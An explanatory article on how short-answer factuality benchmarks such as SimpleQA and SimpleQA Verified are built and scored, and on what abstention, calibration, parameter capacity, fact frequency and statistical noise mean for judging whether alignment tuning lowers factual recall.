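# Does alignment tuning reduce factual accuracy in short-answer question answering?

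## What short-answer factuality benchmarks measure

A short-answer factuality benchmark is a set of questions, each with one brief correct answer, such as a name, date or number. Researchers put the questions to a language model and mark each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The model usually has no search tool or supporting text, so it can answer only from what it stored in training, a setup called closed-book question answering. The share of correct replies is used to estimate factual recall, the ability to produce a stored fact when asked.

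Developers train language models in stages, and the later stages are mostly meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. Some researchers suspect that those stages also reduce its factual accuracy. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing post-training methods usually lower factuality, and calls the loss an "alignment tax", a general term for ability lost through such training. The claim rests on benchmark scores, which depend on several different things.

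### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. After "The capital of Australia is", it will probably produce "Canberra". After a question on its own, it may produce an answer or more quiz questions in the same style, since web pages that contain one quiz question tend to contain others.

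Alignment tuning covers all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate thousands of helpful example answers, such as "Canberra" in reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" Preference tuning uses judgements about which of two answers is better. For example, a rater might prefer a reply that names Canberra to one that names Sydney and explains the answer confidently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to many such judgements, then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones.

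Tuned models also decline to answer, for two unrelated reasons. A model abstains when it lacks the answer, for example by replying "I'm not sure" when asked who received a minor engineering award in 2010. A safety refusal is a response to a request that looks harmful or sensitive, such as one for the synthesis route of a nerve agent, even though the model may well have stored that route from its training text. Most factuality benchmarks score both kinds of reply the same.

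### SimpleQA

Much of the recent work on short answers uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Paid annotators wrote the questions and supplied a web page supporting each answer. Every question needed a single answer that nobody could reasonably dispute. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" doesn't qualify, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. The question has to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time and be available by the end of 2023, so that models with different training cut-offs would face the same task. One question asks on which day the recording industry certified a Carrie Underwood album gold, and another asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married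 in 1985.

The questions also had to be hard. While writing, each trainer saw four replies from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. For most of the collection period, all four replies came from GPT-4 models of various release dates. Towards the end, the team replaced one of them with GPT-3.5 to make the set slightly easier and get some signal on smaller models. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), describes the rule more loosely, as requiring most questions to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

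A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped the question if the two answers disagreed or if all their sources came from one website. A third trainer later answered 1,000 random questions and matched the reference answer on 94.4% of them. Wei and colleagues manually reviewed the 56 mismatches. Fifteen were mistakes by the automatic grader, and thirteen were mistakes by the third trainer, such as giving only the year when the month was also required. The remaining 28, or 2.8% of the sample, were faulty questions, so the team estimates an error rate of about 3% for the whole set.

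A ChatGPT model receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and grades the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, where the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst is correct, with or without the minutes of his goals. A reply that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, and so is one that names both men. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look it up online. A hedged reply is still correct if it contains the right answer and nothing that contradicts it. The grader's instructions include an example, marked correct, that gives the right names but adds that the speaker is unsure and would have to double check. The team read 300 graded replies, a hundred for each grade, and disagreed with the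 grader on two.

SimpleQA's question writers kept questions that GPT-4 models had failed, so low scores are partly a result of how the questions were selected. GPT-4o answers 38.2% of them correctly, but this figure does not estimate the share of facts in general that it can recall. Anthropic's Claude models, which had no part in the selection, did not do well either, and Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the set is hard for models in general. The set also leans toward certain kinds of answers and sources. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers and people 24.1%, and Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

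### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google re-examined SimpleQA a year later in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They found wrong reference answers, a bias towards certain topics, and a lot of repetition, which they attributed to the question writers' incentives. For example, 119 questions asked when a municipality in Colombia was founded, so a model that didn't know those dates would lose up to 2.7 points.

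Their repair removed more than three quarters of the questions. Keeping only questions with distinct source pages cut the set from 4,326 to 3,095, and removing near-duplicates in meaning or wording left 2,664. The team then dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers, which left 1,855, and thinned out over-represented topics and answer types, which left 1,218. A check for sources that contradicted each other reduced the set to 1,073. Cleaning makes a benchmark easier because no model can do well on a question with a wrong answer key. The team therefore discarded questions that leading models all got right until 1,000 remained. This last step is part of the reason models score almost the same on the two sets on average.

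Haas and colleagues also selected for difficulty at earlier steps, favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o scores 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. Some of that fall surely comes from using its wrong answers to help choose the questions.

Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools score close to perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. This means that the questions are answerable and test little besides recall. Only 3.7% of them require any reasoning, such as subtracting one date from another.

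### Other collections of short questions

SimpleQA replaced two older sets that had become too easy. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built one of them, *TriviaQA*, from about 95,000 questions and answers on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They meant it to test reading comprehension and supplied about six documents per question, which researchers leave out when they use TriviaQA closed-book. In a sample of 200 questions, 73.5% contained a phrase that narrows the answer to a fine-grained category, like "which politician" or "what fragrant essential oil". About 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, and only 4% were numbers. TriviaQA questions therefore give a model with a vague memory of the subject much more help than a SimpleQA question that asks for the day, month and year of a gold certification.

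Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from Google queries of eight words or more that several users had issued. They kept queries with a Wikipedia page among the top five results and had annotators mark the answer on the page. Annotators found a short or yes/no answer for only 36% of the queries. Four experts reviewed a sample of the short answers and judged 51% plainly correct, 33% correct but debatable and 16% wrong. The annotators often had several acceptable answers to choose from. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so *Natural Questions* is a noisier benchmark for detecting a loss of two or three points.

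PopQA tests how accuracy varies with the popularity of a question's subject, measured by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced it as a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each Wikidata entry has a subject, a relation and an object, so a book, the relation "author" and a person become a question about who wrote the book. In the paper's tests, even a large GPT-3 model got most questions about obscure subjects wrong. If tuning damages rare facts more than common ones, a set like PopQA can show the difference, which a single average would not.

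To build a Chinese benchmark, He and colleagues had a language model write 10,000 question-answer pairs from encyclopaedia text. Automatic checks against search results removed about 2,840. The team then discarded the 3,690 questions that five models all answered correctly, and human annotators checked the rest, leaving 3,000 questions over 99 subtopics. The team also filtered out sensitive content, so safety refusals should be rare on this set.

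The five models in that filter were all tuned chat models, and two of them, DeepSeek-7B-chat and Baichuan2-7B-chat, were small. The filter discarded 3,690 questions that the tuned models got right. Their base versions would probably have missed a few of these, so the filter removed cases in which a tuned model beats its base version and no cases of the reverse. The remaining questions therefore somewhat favour the base model when the two are compared. Nobody has measured the size of this bias. It also applies to SimpleQA for the GPT-4 models its questions were written against, though outsiders cannot test the base versions of those models.

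*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests professional knowledge instead of trivia. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in law, health, software engineering, business and other fields of work. A typical question is which error JavaScript throws in a particular situation. An automated agent running on GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative publications and revised or discarded ambiguous drafts. The team also tested questions against models from many laboratories to keep the set hard. They concede that GPT-5's wording might favour models of the same family.

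The prompt also differs. Before each question, Jackson and colleagues tell the model to say so if it does not know, adding that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This instruction probably lowers the attempt rate, the share of questions a model answers, so even a single model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience reflects willingness to answer as well as recall. The benchmark also has a fourth grade for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the reference gives 24.8.

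### Why TruthfulQA and MMLU measure something else

Discussions of alignment tuning and truth often cite TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans. Its 817 questions cover subjects where people commonly hold false beliefs, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The facts are mostly easy to find and widely discussed. A model fails by repeating the misconception, which appears in its training text at least as often as the correction. Researchers often run the test as multiple choice. A gain on TruthfulQA is poor evidence about recall, because a tuning method could teach a model to avoid popular errors while its memory for obscure dates got worse, or the other way round.

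MMLU consists of 15,908 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, so the model only has to pick from the answers it is given. He et al. measured how much this helps by having several models answer 300 questions from C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam benchmark, with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 66.8% without the options for Qwen-Max, a large model from Alibaba. It fell from 48.2% to 30.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 47.7% to 19.3% for the small ChatGLM3-6B.

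Blind guessing explains part of the difference. With four options, a model that can answer 30.2% of the questions unaided and guesses at the rest would get a quarter of the remaining 69.8% right, for a total of 47.7%. GPT-3.5 scored 48.2%, so guessing accounts for nearly all of its gap. The same calculation gives 39.5% for ChatGLM3-6B and 75.1% for Qwen-Max, but both scored eight to ten points higher. Evidently they could recognise some correct answers that they did not produce unaided, or rule out some wrong ones. A model could therefore lose some of its ability to recall a fact but still recognise it in a list, and its MMLU score would hardly change. Multiple-choice tests also tend not to allow for abstention, since the usual score counts whichever letter the model picks.

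### From marks to scores

Write N for the number of questions, A for the number the model attempts and C for the number it gets right. The attempt rate is A/N. Accuracy is C/N. Accuracy when attempted, which Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted", is C/A. A model can push accuracy up by answering everything, and it can push accuracy when attempted up by answering only what it is sure of, so SimpleQA combines the two into an F-score, their harmonic mean:

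F = 2 / (N/C + A/C) = 2C / (N + A)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two scores it combines. When the model attempts every question, A equals N and all three scores are equal.

Abstaining pays under this formula less often than one might think. Suppose a model has reached C correct answers in A attempts and now considers one more question that it would otherwise skip. It has a probability p of guessing right. The guess adds 1 to A whatever happens and adds p to C on average, so the expected new score is 2(C + p) / (N + A + 1). The guess helps if

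2(C + p) / (N + A + 1) > 2C / (N + A)

Multiplying out and cancelling common terms leaves p(N + A) > C, or p > C/(N + A). The right-hand side equals F/2, so one more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds F/2.

Wei and colleagues give a weaker version of this result, which they credit to their colleague Adam Kalai: guessing always improves the expected F-score when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. This holds for every model because F cannot exceed 1. The actual threshold is lower, and much lower for weak models. A model with an F-score of 40% benefits from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being correct. At an F-score of 8.6%, GPT-4o-mini's result on SimpleQA, the threshold is about 4%.

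AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers more harshly. Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones and express the result as a percentage of all questions, so the index runs from −100 to 100. Guessing raises a model's expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, all of which attempted at least 42% of the questions.

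Three imaginary models on a test of 100 questions show how the scores diverge.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40.0 | −20 |
| Abstains on 50 questions, mostly ones it would miss | 35 | 15 | 50 | 70% | 46.7 | +20 |
| Abstains on 50 questions, less well chosen | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 33.3 | 0 |

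If the top row is a model before some round of tuning and the middle row is the same model afterwards, accuracy has dropped from 40% to 35%, and a report that gave only accuracy would show a loss. Yet the tuned model makes 45 fewer errors, its F-score is almost seven points higher, and correct minus wrong has risen from −20 to +20. Before tuning, the model got five of the 50 questions it now declines right. That 10% rate is well below the 20% needed for guessing to raise an F-score of 40.

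In the bottom row, the model loses more correct answers by abstaining. It was right on 15 of the 50 questions it now declines, or 30%. That is above the F-score's threshold, so the F-score falls, but below the 50% threshold for correct minus wrong, so that score rises. Whether this model got better or worse depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person asking, which no benchmark can determine.

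Real models with nearly the same F-score can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues report F-scores of 28.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of the total right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9% and got 27.8% right. By subtraction, Claude Opus 4 gave wrong answers to about 16% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 69%.

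The hallucination rate often appears alongside these figures. Jackson and colleagues define it as the share of incorrect replies among all replies that are not fully correct, so it measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 both answered 39% of AA-Omniscience correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively. False answers therefore made up about half of all GPT-5's replies, not 81%.

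### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. A model can be perfectly calibrated with low accuracy, for example if it gets one question in ten right and reports 10% confidence every time.

Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%, and gets 70 of the first group and 45 of the second right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, and the groups have equal weight, so the expected calibration error is 12.5 points. The result depends somewhat on how the answers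 are grouped and on which questions are counted, because a model that may abstain leaves its least certain cases out of the calculation.

This requires a way to measure the model's confidence, and the simplest of several is to ask the model. Wei and colleagues prompted each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but every model they tested was overconfident. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so stated confidence is hard to use for comparing models across stages of training.

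Repeated sampling measures a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Wei and colleagues also asked a model each question 100 times, with its words drawn at random according to its own probabilities, and used the share of samples that gave the most frequent answer as the measure of confidence. If 80 of the 100 samples give the same name, the confidence is 80%. For OpenAI's o1-preview, this share came close to its actual accuracy. They grouped answers by comparing strings of characters, so "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" would count as different answers and lower the measured confidence. Grouping answers by meaning avoids this and gives a measure called semantic confidence, which is the share of samples that agree with the most frequent answer, however they word it.

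The third reading is the probability the model assigns to an answer. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact answer. If a name takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.72. The method needs only one pass through the model and works on both base and tuned models, as long as the researcher has access to the probabilities. It is also sensitive to wording. A model may spread its probability over a bare name, a name with a title and a full sentence, so each looks improbable even when their combined probability is high. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

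Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree. A tuned model may routinely output "95%" even when repeated sampling on the same question produces six different names, so a finding that tuning harms calibration applies only to the confidence measure used.

### How a score can fall

Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark before a round of alignment tuning and 35% after it. The most worrying explanation is that the model has lost facts, meaning that the training changed its weights so that it can no longer produce answers it used to produce. One failed reply is weak evidence of this. He et al. had models answer 50 questions 100 times each and scored the best of the answers, and every model's accuracy rose with the number of tries before levelling off. Models can therefore produce many facts that they miss on the first try. However, success on some try does not prove that the model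 had stored the fact, because in 100 tries it may guess correctly, especially when the answer is a year or a small number. A convincing case for a lost fact would show that the model gave the right answer consistently before tuning and fails to give it afterwards, even under rephrased questions, repeated sampling and a direct demand for a best guess.

The model may also still be able to answer correctly but not give the answer. In that case, the attempt rate falls along with accuracy, and a prompt that requires an answer should restore the lost accuracy. Determining whether the model abstained out of uncertainty or refused for safety reasons requires reading the replies, because the grades don't distinguish between the two. The AA-Omniscience grader, for example, is instructed to mark refusals, empty replies and admissions of ignorance as "not attempted".

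When a model abstains more often, its scores change in the same way whether it is withholding knowledge or making fewer lucky guesses. The model that went from 40 correct answers to 35 while abstaining on 50 questions might have firmly known five of those 50 answers and declined to give them, or it might have known none and previously guessed five correctly, at odds of one in ten. Accuracy, attempt rate and F-score are identical in both cases, but the user loses answers the model knew only in the first. In the second, the model knows as much as before and has stopped giving 45 false answers along with the five lucky guesses. Sampling the earlier model repeatedly can roughly distinguish the two cases, because a fact the model knows appears in most samples, whereas a lucky guess is one of many different answers. The chance of a lucky guess depends on the question. A guess at the year of an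 event succeeds about one time in ten if the context makes the decade clear, but a guess at the exact day almost never does.

Finally, tuning can change the form of an answer without changing its content. Tuned models tend to write longer replies, with background, caveats and sometimes a correction to the question, and any of these additions might lead a grader to misjudge the answer. A program that requires an exact string match marks a full sentence wrong even if it contains the right name. Model graders are more tolerant, but they still need rules for borderline answers. Under the original SimpleQA instructions, a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one is incorrect; Haas and colleagues changed the rule so that it counts as not attempted. They also replaced exact figures with acceptable ranges, so that 8,333 passes where the reference answer is 8,282 United Nations volunteers.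 The use of ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, so a change in grading can affect a score about as much as a two-point gap between a base model and its tuned version.

Comparisons of base and tuned models usually also use different prompts for each. He and colleagues put questions to tuned models through each model's official chat format, but gave base models a few worked examples of questions with short, accurate answers, because a base model may otherwise not answer at all. The examples show the base model that it should give an answer and how long its reply should be. The tuned models got no examples, and some of the difference in scores may come from that alone.

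## Why small models score low

Small language models do badly on short-answer factuality benchmarks, although in mathematics and coding they now match much larger models from a year or two earlier.

The difference comes from what a model has to store. Solving an equation is a procedure that a model can learn from many examples and apply to equations it has never seen. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday with a procedure, so it has to store each birthday separately, and it can do so only in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with fewer parameters has less room for such facts.

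### Reasoning without recall

A table that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025 shows that a small model can do well at math and poorly on factual questions, though the models it covers are now outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, scored 63.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On SimpleQA, o1-mini scored 7.0% and GPT-4o scored 38.2%.

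The same table lists two models that DeepSeek built on one base model of 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, which had extensive reasoning training, scored 79.8% on the AIME, about twice DeepSeek-V3's 39.2%. On SimpleQA, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%. Reasoning seems to help a model recall some facts it has stored, but the gain is much smaller than in mathematics.

OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so open models allow a cleaner comparison. The smallest model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 2.3 billion parameters, or 5 billion with its lookup tables for individual tokens. It scores 37.5% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics exam, while the older Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scores 20.8%. Some of this advantage comes from a thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacked. The two models are about level on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science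 questions. The small model scores lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, with 60.0% to Gemma 3's 67.6%. MMLU-Pro draws more on stored knowledge than the other two tests.

Bojie Li (2026), of the company Pine AI, tracked this split across many more models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. He wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 201 models. For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, he estimated how accuracy changed with release date. At fixed model size, accuracy on his questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), while scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about two points a month. Li concludes that developers have learned to fit more reasoning ability, but no more facts, into each parameter. His interval allows for a gain in recall of up to four points a year, still far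 below the 15 points he would expect if recall had improved as fast as reasoning.

Li also collected the SimpleQA scores that developers had published for open models of known size, but found only ten. The logarithm of the parameter count explained 90% of the variation among them, and at fixed size the scores rose by a negligible 0.03 points a month. Developers mostly publish SimpleQA results for their larger models, so there is little SimpleQA data on small models, and evidence on the smallest has to come from other tests. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports results on LAMA, a set of simple facts posed as sentences to complete. Ordinary models in that paper scored 12.5% at 135 million parameters, 20.8% at 360 million and 40.3% at 3 billion. Scores also varied between training runs at the same size, from 27.3% to 34.7% for models with 1.7 billion parameters.

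### How much a parameter can hold

Nobody knows how many facts a web-scale training set contains, so it is hard to say what share of them a model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They generated millions of fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They used a program to turn these details into short English biographies with varied wording, then trained models from scratch on the biographies alone.

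A randomly chosen fact contains a known amount of information. Picking one of 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300 bits, or about 8.2. A trained model that gives the right university a probability of 1 has stored all 8.2 bits. One that gives it a probability of one half has stored 7.2, and one that still gives it 1/300 has stored nothing. All the attributes, including gender, add up to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

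Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. This held for both deep and shallow models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none exceeded 2.3 bits. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. After some fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about the stored facts, so the figure covers more than word-for-word repetition.

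In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on meaningless strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. The team measured how many bits are needed to specify the training data with the trained model's help, and counted the bits saved as memorised. For instance, if a model assigns a string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 100 bits are enough to specify it, so the model has memorised the other 604.

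As the team added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings.

The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues measured raw storage, with every parameter free to help reproduce arbitrary strings. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the bits in names and attributes, though their models also had to learn English sentences and recognize the same fact in many wordings. Their figure is closer to what a question-answering benchmark tests. Estimates also vary with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-data method to a task with random labels, and its fit gives about 0.8 bits per parameter.

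### An estimate for a model with 4 billion parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters could store 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte. The attributes of each fictional person take up 47.6 bits, so this is enough for about 168 million people. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits.

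The answers to SimpleQA would take up almost none of that space. An exact date within a given century is one of about 36,500 possibilities, or 15 bits. If every answer took that many bits, the whole answer key would take about 65,000, less than one part in 100,000 of the model's capacity. So a small model has room for these facts, but pretraining doesn't favour them over the billions of other things in its training text.

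The 8 billion bits are an upper limit because real training conditions are much less favourable than the experiment's. Many facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times, and at 100 appearances the estimate falls to 4 billion bits. A real model also needs parameters for grammar, code, other languages and reasoning. In addition, most web text is a poor source of facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. The same reduction would leave the 4-billion-parameter model with 200 million bits, enough for about 4 million people instead of 168 million. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two, so capacity depends heavily on how well the model can tell good sources from bad ones.

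A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it when asked. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, models that saw each biography in only one wording could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it. Something similar may happen with an obscure fact that appears on a single web page.

People often run small models on phones and laptops with the parameters rounded to save memory, which can also reduce capacity. In the biography experiments, rounding trained models to 8 bits per parameter did no noticeable harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The loss may be smaller for models like Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind trained with the rounding in mind. Researchers should report which version of a small model they ran alongside its benchmark score.

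### How often a fact appears in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of frequency in real training data. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300, only 33% of such documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

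Even so, the number of relevant documents predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who could see the source text did best on the rarest ones. GPT-Neo models also did much better on rare facts when given the Wikipedia paragraph with the answer, so they apparently understood the questions but lacked the facts.

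The team then tested for cause and effect. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted all the documents relevant to them from a training set, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, it was far less accurate than a model trained on the full set. The deletions removed 30% of the training text, so the new model was slightly worse in general, which may explain some of the difference. *Knowledgeless Language Models* reports a more drastic test, in which names were anonymised throughout the training text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LAMA fell from 34.7% to 3.9%.

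The PopQA results in *When Not to Trust Language Models* support the same conclusion. Accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for nearly every type of question, but the correlation was about 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Guessing probably explains part of the difference. Models often gave the most common answer for a category, such as "red" when asked for a colour, and could sometimes infer a country from a name. These guesses are right about as often for obscure subjects as for famous ones, and they make up more of a small model's correct answers.

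Facts about a popular subject can still be rare. Li compared questions about the name of something, such as a bridge or museum, with questions about when it opened or was founded. For prominent subjects, with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models got the name right 73% of the time and the year 47%. A page about a famous bridge nearly always includes its name but seldom its opening year. Nearly a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, which puts small models at a disadvantage. Relative to the subject's prominence, the hardest category in Li's data was the founding years of towns and other places, and the original SimpleQA has many such questions.

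### What scaling does for rare facts

The studies seem to disagree about how much larger models help with rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that accuracy on the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA was about 15% at 6 billion parameters, 16% at 20 billion and 19% for the largest GPT-3 model. It concludes that scaling mainly improves recall of popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions in Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and they consider scaling very helpful.

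Li's results at seven levels of obscurity suggest how both can be right. At the easiest level, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by 7 points, since even small models knew most of the answers. The gain was 30 points at the fourth level and only 2 at the seventh, where nearly all models failed. A larger model therefore improves most on facts that were slightly too rare for the smaller one. Accuracy on much rarer facts will stay flat until the models get big enough.

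Part of this pattern comes from how Li chose his questions. He sorted most of them into levels by which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped the roughly 15% on which a smaller reference model did better than a larger one. This makes the link between size and accuracy look more consistent than it is, but it can't account for the whole link, because Kandpal and colleagues found a similar one without such a filter.

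SimpleQA is hard even for GPT-4 models, and most of its answers are probably well beyond what a model with a few billion parameters can recall. Doubling the size of such a model would barely raise its score.

Scaling is also an inefficient way to learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extended their trend line to estimate how large BLOOM would have to be to match people, or a strong system with access to documents, on the rare Natural Questions. They estimate 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, although they give 10¹⁵ in their introduction for rare questions in general. I would not read either number as a forecast, because the line runs so far past the data, but such large estimates are why developers turn to search. In the PopQA tests, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with one retrieved paragraph beat the largest GPT-3 model without one.

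### Estimating the size of closed models from what they know

If recall depends so heavily on size, it can be used to estimate the size of models whose developers keep that secret. Li fitted a line to 93 open models of known size and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added 15.9 points to accuracy on his questions. The line predicts a score of about 34% for a model with 4 billion parameters, 50% for 40 billion and 66% for 400 billion. A closed model's size can be estimated by finding the parameter count at which the line matches its score.

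The estimates are coarse, with a 90% prediction interval that spans a factor of about three in each direction. GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%, could therefore have anywhere from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. Above one trillion parameters, the line is based on only two open models. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates size from how well a model reproduces fragments of well-known texts, and presents the results as lower bounds.

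Some of Li's errors in estimating model size look like effects of tuning. From his line, he estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Claude Opus 4.8 has 236 billion. Li doubts that the model shrank. The newer version declines to answer far more often, and his scoring gives no credit for that. Because the line is so shallow, withholding five points' worth of correct answers makes a model look half its size. Li's estimates can also be wrong for open models. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but his estimate is only about 18 billion, and he again suspects a tendency to decline. He infers this tendency from the models' behaviour. Requiring the same models to give a best guess would test his explanation directly.

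### Detecting a change in a very low score

Low scores make it hard to tell whether tuning has done any damage. A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On the 4,326 questions of the full SimpleQA, a score of 5% has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/4,326), or 0.33 percentage points. On the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, it is 0.69 points. The usual 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, so a score of 5% on SimpleQA Verified is compatible with a true rate of about 3.6% to 6.4%.

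When two scores come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of a single score. It is 0.47 points with 4,326 questions in each set and 0.97 points with 1,000. With 1,000 questions, a one-point drop is therefore about one standard error and isn't evidence of a real decline, while a two-point drop is borderline.

A loss of accuracy is harder to detect in a model with a low score because the model has few correct answers to begin with. If tuning made a tenth of the correct answers wrong, a score of 40% would fall by 4 points, but a score of 5% would fall by only half a point. For the same number of questions, the standard error is also smaller at 5% than at 40%, but not by enough to make up for the smaller drop.

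| Score before tuning | Questions | Standard error of the score | Drop if a tenth is lost | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4,326 | 0.74 points | 4 points | 5.4 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 1.55 points | 4 points | 2.6 |
| 5% | 4,326 | 0.33 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.69 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 |

If alignment tuning reduces accuracy by the same proportion in two models, the drop will be obvious in one that starts at 40% on the full SimpleQA but too small to notice in one that starts at 5% on SimpleQA Verified.

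Researchers can judge a drop in accuracy more reliably by comparing a model's answers before and after tuning question by question, and counting only the questions whose mark changed. If b questions went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the net loss is b − c, and its standard error is about √(b + c), assuming tuning made no real difference. For example, a model might fall from 50 correct answers to 40 on 1,000 questions. If it lost 15 and gained 5, the standard error is 4.5, so the net loss of 10 is fairly convincing. If it lost 35 and gained 25, the standard error is 7.7, and the same fall could easily be chance. Small models that guess a lot will tend to resemble the second case. Published tables usually give only the totals, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

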